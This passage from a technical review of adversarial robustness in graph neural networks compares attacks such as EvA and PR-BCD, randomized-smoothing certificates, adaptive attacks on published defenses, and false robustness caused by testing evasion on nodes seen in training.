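| 20% | 35.4 | 47.2 | 52.9 | 57.4 |

At 1%, the difference between EvA and PR-BCD is about as large as the variation between splits, but at 10% it is 16.5 points. At 5%, EvA did more damage with the per-node limits than PR-BCD did without them, even though many more graphs are allowed without the limits.

EvA does better partly because it can minimise accuracy directly, while a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute such as the tanh margin. An earlier genetic attack, by Dai and colleagues in 2018, scored its candidates by cross-entropy. At a 10% budget, a new implementation of that attack left the GCN with 76.9% accuracy. Scoring by accuracy instead reduced this to 48.3%, and adding the more selective replacement of pairs reduced it to 42.0%.

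*EvA* also identifies two ways gradients mislead an attacker. First, a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but an attacker has to add or remove a whole edge. In the invented citation graph, paper P and its two neighbours have an average score of 1. The gradient for adding an edge to a paper with a score of −2 is −1, which suggests that adding the whole edge would lower the average to 0 and flip the prediction. The actual average would be (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, so the attack would fail. On Cora-ML, the gradient sometimes had the wrong sign.

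Gradients also treat each edge separately, so they can miss edges that only work together. Suppose a model averages twice, as a two-layer GCN does, and the attacker cannot link a theory paper directly to a hostile paper H with a score of −8. The theory paper has a score of 1, paper X has a score of 2, and none of the three has any links yet. Linking only the theory paper to X raises the theory paper's final score to 1.5. Linking only X to H leaves it at 1, because no path connects the theory paper to X. Adding both links lets H affect the theory paper through X, which lowers the theory paper's final score to about −0.08 and flips the prediction.

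Tests on single nodes fit this explanation. PR-BCD did better when the attacker could change only one edge, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten edge changes per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed to flip 16 nodes and EvA failed to flip two.

EvA's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 1,024 candidates in each of 500 rounds, it evaluates about 512,000 altered graphs, compared with about 600 rounds of gradient updates for PR-BCD in the same experiments. It saves time by joining many altered copies into one large graph and running the model on all of them at once. On PubMed, the two attacks gave similar results when each ran for less than a minute. With more time and memory, EvA kept improving while PR-BCD barely changed.

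On ogbn-arxiv, the basic version of EvA was slightly weaker than PR-BCD at a 1% budget, leaving 66.9% accuracy compared with 66.3%. Dividing the target nodes into groups and attacking one group after another reduced accuracy under EvA to 61.1%. The same method also helped PR-BCD substantially, but EvA remained stronger.

EvA is therefore a good candidate for a standard test, but it is not yet equivalent to AutoAttack. Its result depends on how long it runs and, on large graphs, on whether the tester divides the targets. Since it keeps finding more harmful graphs the longer it runs, even the lowest accuracy it has found may be well above the true robust accuracy.

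### A lower bound from random noise

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy without searching for the worst change. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) presents one that works for any GNN. It uses randomized smoothing, in which the model classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The certificate applies to this prediction, not to the original model's.

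The proof is easiest to follow if the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with a probability of 0.6, and the classifier labels a certain paper "theory" in 98% of the noisy copies. An attacker then removes five edges. The noise had already deleted those five edges in 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, of the original copies, and these copies look exactly like random copies of the attacked graph. The classifier chose another class in only 2% of the original copies. Even if all of those were among the 7.8%, they would make up only 2/7.8, or about 26%, of the vote on the attacked graph, so "theory" would keep its majority and the prediction would not change.

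In general, if a share $p$ of the copies votes for the winning class and the noise deletes edges with probability $p_-$, the prediction is safe against $r$ removed edges or $r$ added edges if:

$$\text{removed: } \; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r}} > \frac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{added: } \; p \cdot p_-^{\,r} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Added edges are harder to certify because the proof can rely only on the copies in which the noise deletes all of them. At a deletion rate of 0.6, the noise deletes both of two added edges in only 36% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify the prediction. Bojchevski and colleagues also found additions to be the hardest case in their experiments.

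The full method also adds random edges, but at a much lower rate than it deletes edges. Earlier certificates for this kind of data flipped everything with the same probability, which doesn't work for graphs. Even a rate of 1% would give each paper in Cora-ML about 28 random links, compared with about six real ones. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues deleted edges at a rate of 40% but added them at a rate of only 0.002%, or about 0.06 random links per paper.

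They estimated the vote from a million random copies because nobody can compute it exactly, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence. Certifying all the test papers in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. Geisler and colleagues warn that even this method may be too slow for the largest graphs, because it runs the model so many times.

Gosch and colleagues reported attacks and certificates for the same types of model on Citeseer. The table gives accuracies (%) for an ordinary GCN and an adversarially trained GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much to rely on nodes at each distance.

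| Test | GCN | GPRGNN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, clean graph | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| Original model, PR-BCD at 10% | 51.7 | 67.6 |
| Smoothed model, clean graph | 38.3 | 71.2 |
| Smoothed model, certified for 3 additions | 1.7 | 70.7 |
| Smoothed model, certified for 5 deletions | 4.8 | 70.7 |

For the GCN, accuracy is 51.7% under the attack, but the certificate guarantees only 1.7% for three additions. Much of this 50-point gap probably comes from the noise used for smoothing. Gosch and colleagues report a rate of 1% for random additions, or about 33 random links per paper, compared with about three real ones. The smoothed GCN was right only 38.3% of the time even without an attacker. The adversarially trained GPRGNN lost little accuracy from the same noise, and nearly all of its correct predictions had certificates.

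GPRGNN's certified accuracy is higher than its accuracy under attack, which is possible because the two figures are bounds on different quantities. The certificate is for the smoothed model and allows three additions against each paper separately, while PR-BCD attacks the original model with one budget for all the test papers. If these papers have the average number of links, the budget is about 47 changes for some 330 papers.

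To find both bounds for one model, a tester would have to attack the smoothed version under the same limits as the certificate. This takes a lot of computation because each altered graph requires a separate vote. With the 100,000 random copies that Gosch and colleagues used, testing EvA's 512,000 candidates would require about 51 billion runs of the model. *EvA* attacks smoothed models using far fewer copies during the search and the full number only to check the final result.

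## How did defenses fare against attacks designed to break them?

Researchers who propose a defense for graphs usually test it on graphs altered to fool an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that most of these graphs came from Nettack or Metattack, whose surrogate models contain no defense. Such a test shows whether a defense stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who does know can be far more dangerous, as image researchers had learned by 2018, when Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defenses they examined. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested graph defenses against this second kind of attacker.

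### Seven defenses out of 49

"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" sorted 49 published defenses by whether they change the graph, the training procedure or the design of the model. The researchers then picked one defense from each main subgroup, usually the most cited, but took two from the subgroup that cleans the graph in advance, because its two best-known defenses work in unrelated ways. They chose all seven before running any experiments, so they couldn't select the ones that turned out to be easy to break.

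| Defense | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | graph | deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
| SVD-GCN | graph | keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix |
| ProGNN | graph | learns a corrected graph together with the model's weights |
| GRAND | training | blanks out random nodes' features and rewards consistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | design | gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, in every layer |
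| RGCN | design | represents each node by a bell curve and plays down uncertain features |
| Soft-Median-GDC | design | replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median |

Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training off the list for three reasons. The method needs a clean graph to start from, and in a poisoning attack the defender has only the poisoned one. A full poisoning attack on it would also take a great deal of computation, since the attacker would have to simulate a training run that contains many attacks. Finally, they thought the gains reported so far came from other tricks used alongside it. Gosch and colleagues later studied adversarial training separately.

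Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the defenses on Citeseer and a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links. They split each dataset at random five times, using 10% of the papers for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They attacked every defense in four settings, combining evasion or poisoning with a global or a targeted attack. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the links. For the targeted attacks, they drew 120 papers per split, each with between one and 25 links, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the targeted paper had links.

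Many of the defenses did badly with the settings their developers recommended. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore looked for settings that made each defense more robust without lowering its clean accuracy, and tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. Otherwise, a defense could have beaten the GCN merely because it was better tuned.

### How the attack on SVD-GCN works

An adjacency matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. SVD-GCN keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns, which gives a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Its developers had noticed that Nettack's changes mostly affected the weak patterns, so discarding those should remove much of the attack while keeping the graph's main structure.

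Suppose a citation graph contains two surveys, one on theory and one on neural networks, each linked to nine other papers on its subject, with no other links. Four patterns describe this graph exactly, so a filter that keeps only the four strongest patterns doesn't change it. An attacker then links one of the theory papers to one of the neural network papers. The new graph needs six patterns, and after the filter drops the two weakest, the malicious link has only about a quarter of its original weight.

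But if the attacker links the theory paper to the *survey* of neural networks, four patterns are still enough, and the malicious link passes through the filter at full weight.

An attacker who ignores the filter wastes much of the budget on links of the first kind. The gradient is little help, because the calculation that finds the patterns is very sensitive to small changes in the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided this calculation by estimating in advance how much of each new edge would survive:

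$$\text{filter}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{filter}(A) + \delta A \circ W \qquad \text{with} \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \quad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, $v_k$ is the $k$-th strongest pattern (an eigenvector of $A$), and $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. $P_{jj}$ measures how well the strongest patterns capture node $j$. In the example, it is 1 for each survey and 1/9 for every other paper. The estimated weight is therefore 0.11 for the link between two ordinary papers and 0.56 for the link to the survey. Both estimates are too low, but the attacker can still use them to choose the right link.

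Mujkanovic and colleagues used the approximation only to find the changes, then tested the altered graph on the complete defense, with its real filter. On Cora-ML, accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the links, or about 100. In one of the tests it fell to 9%, which is worse than guessing among the seven topics at random. As in the example, the attack mostly created links to papers that already had many.

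The SVD-GCN paper had included its own adaptive attack, which took Nettack's changes and replaced their strongest patterns with those of the clean graph. That attack did less damage, even though it could make fractional changes throughout the matrix, which the ordinary budget forbids. An adaptive attack is therefore not necessarily a good one.

The other defenses needed different methods. Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break, while SVD-GCN took three days, because the attacker only has to choose papers that Jaccard-GCN's similarity filter won't separate. ProGNN was much harder to break. At first, the altered graphs fooled it only if the defender trained with the same random starting values as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different starting values and picking one at random for each step of the attack. They also left out a slow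 part of ProGNN's training when searching for changes, and started some searches from a graph that already fooled a GCN.

For poisoning, "Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" introduced Meta-PGD, which combines Metattack's calculation with PGD's fractional edges. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful overall, though Metattack did better in some cases.

### The envelope curve and the area under it

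Mujkanovic and colleagues tested each defense against several attacks at many budgets. Like the image researchers, they judged each defense by its worst result, keeping only the lowest accuracy at each budget. For example, if three attacks that change 5% of the edges leave accuracies of 77%, 75% and 74%, the result at 5% is 74%. An attacker with a larger budget can always reuse a smaller attack, so the result at 6% can't be higher than 74%. Joining the results across budgets gives the envelope curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows.

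To turn the curve into a single score, Mujkanovic and colleagues compared it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only the nodes' features. Changes to edges cannot affect an MLP. Once a GNN's accuracy falls below the MLP's, the defender would do better to throw the graph away, so the score ignores larger budgets. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

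Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy on the envelope curve at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal.

Suppose a defense's accuracy falls in a straight line from 82% on the clean graph to 58% when the attacker can change 15% of the edges, a loss of 1.6 points for each 1% of edges. If the MLP's accuracy is 62%, the defense starts 20 points above it and drops to the same level at a budget of 12.5%. The area between the two accuracy lines up to that budget is a triangle with a height of 20 and a width of 12.5, so it is 125.

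Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the area so that an MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%. Over budgets of up to 15%, the always-right model's area would be 38 × 15 = 570. The defense's area is 125, so it scores 125/570, or about 22%.

A second defense might start at 72% and fall only to 66%. It would be 8 points more accurate than the first at the largest budget, but its area would be only 105, for a score of about 18%. Its score is lower because it is less accurate on clean graphs and under small attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues intended this, but somebody who expects heavy attacks might still prefer the second defense, so readers need the curve as well as the score.

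For targeted attacks, they used the area without subtracting a baseline. Those attacks flipped nearly all the chosen nodes within the largest budget, so the area measures how quickly this happened as the budget grew.

### What was left of the defenses

The scores were on average 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative fall in the area, not a loss of 40 percentage points of accuracy, so it would reduce the score in the example above from 22% to about 13%.

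The comparison probably makes the original papers look better than they should. For the global transfer attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks against a GCN and kept the strongest at each budget, a harder test than most defenses had faced before.

Almost half of the defenses did worse than the undefended GCN under global attacks, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. The results also depended on the dataset. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. Researchers had developed most defenses on these two graphs alone, so nobody knew how well they would work on others.

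One experiment on a larger graph gave a similar result. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted Jaccard-GCN's filter to ogbn-arxiv and attacked it with PR-BCD. The filter helped somewhat against a transferred attack, but the defended model did slightly worse than a plain GCN against an adaptive one. They ran this test only once, so the small difference could be due to chance.

All of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, which complicates the comparison with the GCN. A defense may score higher than the GCN because nobody has yet found the right attack on it. A lower score is more convincing evidence that a defense is less robust than the GCN. Many researchers had spent years developing attacks specifically for the GCN, so its bound is probably tighter than those of the defenses.

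Mujkanovic and colleagues also found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The defenses with the highest clean accuracy tended to have the highest RAUC as well, whereas image researchers often have to give up some of one to gain the other. Part of this result comes from the measure itself, because higher clean accuracy raises the starting point of the curve and therefore the area under it. Still, none of the seven defenses became much more robust by giving up clean accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues do not rule out a trade-off for better defenses.

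The strongest attacks differed from one defense to another. Against SVD-GCN, they added links to papers that already had many, while against GNNGuard they linked papers with very similar features. Adding links was more effective than removing them against most models, but removing links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. A single altered graph is therefore unlikely to defeat every defense.

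A paper's number of links affected its vulnerability less than many researchers had assumed. Global attacks flipped papers with few and many links at similar rates. In targeted attacks, the number of changes needed to flip a paper grew roughly in proportion to its number of links. An attacker allowed one change per existing link flipped about the same share of papers with five links as of papers with one.

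### A test set of altered graphs

Designing an adaptive attack takes work, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their experiments as a quick first test. A researcher with a new defense can run it on these graphs and compare its accuracy with a GCN's. If the defense is no more accurate than the GCN on even one of the graphs, it isn't robust in the worst case, and the researcher doesn't need to design a new attack to prove it.

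Graphs designed to break one defense often did serious damage to others, and those designed to break ProGNN transferred especially well. In poisoning attacks, combining the graphs designed for ProGNN and RGCN gave nearly the strongest transfer attack on every model.

But passing the test proves very little, because none of the graphs was designed to attack the new defense. In the global tests on Cora-ML, an attack built for the model itself did more damage than any attack transferred from a single other model in 15 of 16 cases. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that if someone had invented SVD-GCN after the test set came out, and the set had contained no graphs designed to attack it, SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test. Yet in the global tests, the attack designed for SVD-GCN did far more damage to it than those designed for the other six defenses.

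The test set contains only attacks that have been used before. A defense that fails against any of them is clearly weak, but one that withstands them all may still be vulnerable to an obvious attack that isn't in the set.

### Do real attackers know the defense?

A fraudster usually doesn't know which model a bank uses, let alone its weights or its filter for suspicious transactions, so an attack that assumes full knowledge may seem too pessimistic to the people running such a system. Mujkanovic and colleagues partly agree, noting that transfer attacks also matter for security because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything.

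They reply that a model which withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that others could find. A defender who tests only against today's uninformed attackers may have to repair the system whenever attackers learn more. They also argue that researchers who propose a defense are responsible for showing that it works, and should make a reasonable effort to break it themselves.

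Their own transfer results strengthen this reply. Graphs designed to fool one defense can still do a lot of damage to another, even if the attacker knows nothing about the second. Many defenses also rely on rules that are easy to guess, such as distrusting links between dissimilar nodes. A fraudster could get around that rule by copying an honest customer's profile, without seeing the bank's code.

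The objection does justify reporting results against transfer attacks separately, as tests against a weaker attacker. A defense that stops only uninformed attackers may still be useful, provided that its developers state this limit.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, raises a separate concern that real attackers may not be free to change any edge they like. This concern is about which changes an attacker can make, so it also applies to transfer attacks. The remedy is to set a more realistic budget or list of permitted changes and still let the attacker adapt to the defense within those limits.

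### Defenses tested since 2025

Some recent papers use the term "adaptive attack" for a transfer attack. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense for models that other people have already trained, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns small additions to the features of nodes that look suspicious. Its adaptive test used the published graphs aimed at SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. Those attacks were adaptive against the four older defenses but did not account for GPromptShield's additions.

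Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, propose ProGAP, which trains a detector of malicious edges on one graph and adapts it to others. They assume the attacker has full access to the detector and conclude that ProGAP withstands such an attacker. But the attacks in their experiment don't appear to have been tailored to each model. They describe the attacks as "targeting classical defenses", and SVD-GCN kept about 66% accuracy on Cora-ML under evasion, although Mujkanovic and colleagues had pushed it below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. An adaptive attack should have done far more damage unless it was allowed to change very few edges.

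Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, came closer to a proper test. RGDM generates artificial labelled nodes, with their own edges, and adds them to the attacked graph before training to give the model more clean examples to learn from. They tested it on top of SG-GSR, an existing robust GNN, against an attacker who knows the whole procedure and runs Metattack on the enlarged graph. A second version of the attack also follows the gradient through RGDM's step for selecting trusted edges. The table shows how many percentage points RGDM added to SG-GSR's accuracy when the attacker could change 25% of the edges.

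| Dataset | Ordinary Metattack | Attack on the enlarged graph | Also through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Citeseer | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Polblogs | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| PubMed | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

RGDM's advantage is larger against the informed attackers than against the ordinary one, although an effective adaptive attack should shrink it. On Cora, SG-GSR alone was 3.0 points less accurate in the first informed test than in the ordinary one, but only 1.3 points less accurate with RGDM. The attack may therefore have exploited SG-GSR more than RGDM.

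The attacker also acts only after RGDM has generated its artificial nodes. In practice, an attacker would poison the graph earlier and could try to make RGDM generate harmful nodes. Wang and colleagues say their results support robustness to the attacks they tested, not to every white-box attack.

The largest gains come from *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025). Their defense, GPR-GAE, is a separate model that repairs the graph before an ordinary GNN classifies the nodes. They add and remove random edges, then train the model to restore the original graph. At test time, it makes up to five passes over the graph, adjusting the weight of each edge a little further each time.

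GPR-GAE adjusts weights gradually rather than deleting edges outright, so an attacker can compute gradients through the repair step and the classifier together. Lee and Park did this with PR-BCD in the inductive setting. The table shows accuracy (%) on Cora, with attack budgets as a share of the target nodes' edges.

| Model | No attack | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
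| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 |

At the largest attack budget, GPR-GAE more than doubles the GCN's accuracy, without losing accuracy on the clean graph. This is much better than any of the seven older defenses did under adaptive attack, though the settings differ too much for an exact comparison.

Lee and Park tested older repair methods, including SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN, only with attacks transferred from a GCN, because those methods do not allow a direct gradient attack. On PubMed at a budget of 50%, SVD-GCN kept 61.4% accuracy, compared with 24.1% for the plain GCN. These two numbers alone would make SVD-GCN look like an excellent defense.

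GPR-GAE's result also needs checking with other kinds of attack. Image defenses that process a picture repeatedly have sometimes looked robust only because the gradient became too small for attacks to use. Lee and Park measured how much one pass of GPR-GAE shrinks the difference between two altered versions of Cora. In 100 random pairs, at most 40% of the difference remained. Five passes at that rate would reduce it to about 1%, and the attacker's gradient could shrink similarly. A small gradient can still point in the right direction, so this doesn't mean that PR-BCD failed.

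A search that uses no gradients would be a good way to test a complete defense. *EvA* needs only a model's predictions, so a tester can run it without replacing any of the defense's parts. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since the tester would have to repair and classify every altered graph that the search tries.

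## Why can testing on nodes seen in training give false robustness?

Even a strong adaptive attack gives a misleading result if the model was trained on the clean test graph. This happens when researchers test evasion attacks in the transductive setting, because the defender has the test nodes' original edges before the attacker changes them.

Gosch and colleagues show in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* how a defender can use this knowledge to appear perfectly robust. They list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which tested evasion attacks in the transductive setting.

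### A defense that stores the graph

Suppose a researcher trains a GNN on Cora and saves a copy of the graph. At test time, the program ignores the graph it receives and runs the GNN on the saved copy. If the GNN classifies 80 of 100 test papers correctly on the clean graph, it classifies the same 80 correctly after an attack of any size, because the attacker's changes never reach it.

Gosch and colleagues' Proposition 1 says that this works for any GNN. Let $f$ be the GNN, $\tilde f$ the same GNN with the saved copy, $L_{\text{clean}}$ the number of test nodes misclassified on the clean graph, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the number misclassified under the worst permitted attack. Then:

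$$L_{\text{clean}}(f) = L_{\text{clean}}(\tilde f) = L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f)$$

Proposition 2 says that the saved copy also solves the problem that adversarial training is meant to solve, which is to find the weights with the lowest worst-case error. The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker may always leave the graph unchanged, so a model's worst-case error is at least as high as its clean error.
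2. No choice of weights can therefore bring the worst-case error below the lowest clean error that any weights achieve.
3. Take the weights with the lowest clean error and add the saved copy. By Proposition 1, the worst-case error of this model equals its clean error, so no other weights can do better.

If the best GNN of a certain design misclassifies 18 of 100 test papers on the clean graph, no GNN of that design can make fewer than 18 errors under attack. That best GNN makes exactly 18 if it classifies the papers using a saved copy of the clean graph, even though it has never been trained on an attack.

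The third step assumes that ordinary training finds the weights with the fewest errors on the test nodes. Nobody can guarantee this, because the labels of those nodes are hidden. But Proposition 1 holds without this assumption and is enough to show that the test is unfair.

Neither proposition holds if the test nodes are new. The worst-case error is then an average over the graphs that could arise after training:

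$$L_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{G'}\Big[\max_{\tilde G' \in B(G')} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde G')_i \neq y_i\big]\Big]$$

Here $G'$ is the graph after it has grown, $I$ is the set of new nodes, and $B(G')$ is the set of graphs that the attacker can make from $G'$. A saved copy of Cora does not include next year's papers, so a program that restores the copy cannot classify them. If the program keeps a new paper but undoes every edge change, it removes the paper's genuine citations along with the malicious ones.

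A saved copy can still help a little in the inductive setting, because if an attacker links two old papers, the defender can notice the extra edge and delete it. This is one reason the search in *EvA* considers only changes that involve at least one of the attacked nodes.

### Adversarial training and self-training

Few researchers would knowingly propose a defense that just stores the test graph, but some common training methods can have much the same effect.

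Adversarial training on graphs works much as it does on images, but the attacks change edges instead of pixels. Each new attack starts from the clean graph.

Self-training makes up for a shortage of labels. The researcher trains a first model on the labelled nodes and uses it to predict a label for every unlabelled node. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. A second model then starts from scratch and trains on all the nodes, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were correct. Combined with adversarial training, the objective is:

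$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde G \in B(G)} \Big\{ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{labelled}} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unlabelled}} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, \hat y_i\big) \Big\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the second model's weights, $\ell$ is the training error, and $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label that the first model gave node $i$ on the clean graph.

In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. For their transductive experiments on Cora, Gosch and colleagues used 140 labelled papers for training, 140 for validation and all the others for testing. The second sum therefore trains the second model to give the test papers, on attacked graphs, the same labels that the first model gave them before any attack. If the first model labelled paper P "theory", the second is trained to label P "theory" even when an attack changes P's citations.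 The robustness test then has the model label the same papers on attacked graphs, which is the task it was trained on.

### Where the earlier gains came from

In 2019, Xu and colleagues reported that adversarial training made GNNs more robust. To find out why, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges.

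Most of the gain came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to self-training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. Gosch and colleagues found the same pattern with other GNNs, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer.

This result alone does not prove that the models had memorised the test papers, because self-training can also help with new nodes. Their experiment with GPRGNN is stronger evidence. GPRGNN applies a small MLP to each node's features, then combines the results from nodes at different distances:

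$$\text{scores} = \sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H$$

$H$ holds the MLP's output for every node, and $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with weights like those in a GCN, so $\hat A^k$ passes information along $k$ links. The model learns the numbers $\gamma_k$, and if it sets all of them except $\gamma_0$ to zero, the edges have no effect. A GCN can't ignore a node's neighbours in this way.

Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with self-training and an adversary that could make as many changes as the graph had edges. They then tested it transductively against several attacks with the same budget. The table shows its accuracy (%).

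| Dataset | No attack | PGD | PR-BCD | Greedy gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Cora-ML | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| Citeseer | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |

With this budget an attacker can rewire most of the graph, yet accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. A GCN trained the same way on Cora lost accuracy quickly.

Gosch and colleagues explain that GPRGNN had learned to act like an MLP and had memorised which pseudo-label belonged to which paper's features. The attacks changed only edges, so the model could still match each test paper's words to its memorised pseudo-label. GPRGNN could ignore the edges and remain accurate because the first model had already used the clean edges to produce the pseudo-labels.

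Keeping the test nodes out of training prevents this false robustness. A rule against saving the graph would not have prevented it, because the model stored the answers in its weights.

### Results on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments in the inductive setting. They set aside 10% of the nodes for testing and removed them from the training graph. Self-training could still use the other unlabelled nodes, but it no longer produced pseudo-labels for the test nodes.

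The table shows GPRGNN's accuracy (%) on the unseen nodes when PR-BCD could change 25% of their edges. The adversarial training also used PR-BCD, with a budget of 20%.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.0 | 60.8 | 66.3 |
| Citeseer | 45.9 | 57.6 | 64.3 |
| Cora-ML | 46.6 | 54.9 | 69.0 |
| PubMed | 42.7 | 50.8 | 68.8 |

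Self-training added 8 to 12 points even though it could not reveal anything about the test nodes, so some of the gain in the transductive experiments may have been real. Adversarial training added another 5.5 points on Cora and 18 on PubMed. The resulting models were at least as accurate as an ordinary GCN on all four clean graphs.

However, the near-perfect robustness disappeared. On Cora, the accuracy of the model with both kinds of training fell from 79.9% on the clean graph to 66.3% under attack. The two experiments used different training budgets, so memorisation alone does not explain the gap between their results.

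The choice of GNN mattered a lot. With a GCN, adding adversarial training to self-training changed accuracy under the same attack by −1.7 to +2.4 points. Gosch and colleagues attribute GPRGNN's advantage to its flexibility, which had also let it memorise the answers in the transductive setting.

The gains were also much smaller on ogbn-arxiv, where every training paper has a label, so self-training adds nothing. Training GPRGNN against LR-BCD, which limits the changes at each node, improved its accuracy under that attack by about one percentage point or less for most budgets. Under PR-BCD with a 10% budget, the model was less accurate after training against PR-BCD (44.4%) than after ordinary training (50.3%). Adversarial training works well on several small graphs, but these results do not show that it is a dependable defense for large ones.

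### The KDD Cup 2020 competition

Memorisation can also defeat an injection attack. The KDD Cup 2020 contest used a citation graph of 659,574 papers, including 50,000 test papers. Attackers had no access to the models they were attacking, but could inject up to 500 fake papers with up to 100 links each. That allowed at most 50,000 links, enough for one per test paper.

The test papers were in the training graph, without their labels. Zheng and colleagues point out that a defender could therefore memorise the genuine papers and identify the injected ones. The simplest way would be to keep a list of all 659,574 papers and delete any paper not on it. Injection does not change the existing papers or the links between them, so this would restore the original graph exactly.

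Qinkai Zheng, first author of the Graph Robustness Benchmark paper, had published a first-place solution to the contest with his team. The benchmark keeps its test nodes out of training to avoid false robustness.

The leading teams seem to have relied on other methods. THUDM's *GIAAD*, a release of the competition's data and best entries, includes 12 top defenses. Most of them removed suspicious papers (for example, those with more than 90 links or a feature with an absolute value above 0.4), rescaled the features, or used only a sample of each paper's neighbours. *Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense*, by Pham, Pham and Dang, describes a similar entry that filtered and rescaled the features before applying a GCN.

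The attack results also suggest that not every team used a list. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best attack in the competition reduced the defenses' weighted average accuracy by 3.7%, and the paper's own later attack by 8.08%. A defense that deleted every unknown paper would have lost no accuracy under either attack.

Even so, the filters could benefit from the transductive setting. A team could check in advance how many of the actual test papers a threshold would remove, and adjust it to keep nearly all of them. On a real platform, the defender has not yet seen the honest users who will join next month. Some of them may look unusual, and the platform cannot delete every new account.

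### When the transductive setting is fair

The transductive setting suits poisoning attacks, because the attacker changes the graph before the defender trains on it. A model that memorises this graph memorises the malicious edges too. The setting also matches some real tasks. For example, an archive might want to fill in missing topics for papers it already holds, without knowing that somebody has inserted false citations.

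The test is fair only if the defender has no access to the clean graph. The defender can use pseudo-labels from a model trained on the poisoned graph, and can choose filter thresholds and other settings using that graph. If a researcher instead tunes a defense on the clean graph and then tests it on a poisoned version, the tuned settings carry some information about the clean graph that the defender should not have.

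For evasion attacks, Gosch and colleagues recommend the inductive setting. They argue that robustness at test time matters most when a graph can also change for legitimate reasons. If every change is malicious, the defender can ignore them all and keep using the old graph.

A transductive evasion test can still help compare attacks on the same trained model, but the size of the differences may not carry over to the inductive setting. *EvA* uses the inductive setting for its main results and reports transductive ones in an appendix. With a budget of 15% on Cora-ML, EvA reduced a GCN's accuracy to 37.7% in the inductive test, compared with 52.7% for PR-BCD. In the transductive test, all three attacks left accuracy between 58.7% and 60.8%. The training graphs also differed between the two tests, so memorisation may not be the only reason the results differ.

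Ngo and colleagues' 2026 re-evaluation also uses the transductive setting, for both poisoning and evasion. The memorisation problem affects only the evasion results, and it is most serious for models that learn from clean predictions for the test nodes.

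## What did the Graph Robustness Benchmark standardise?

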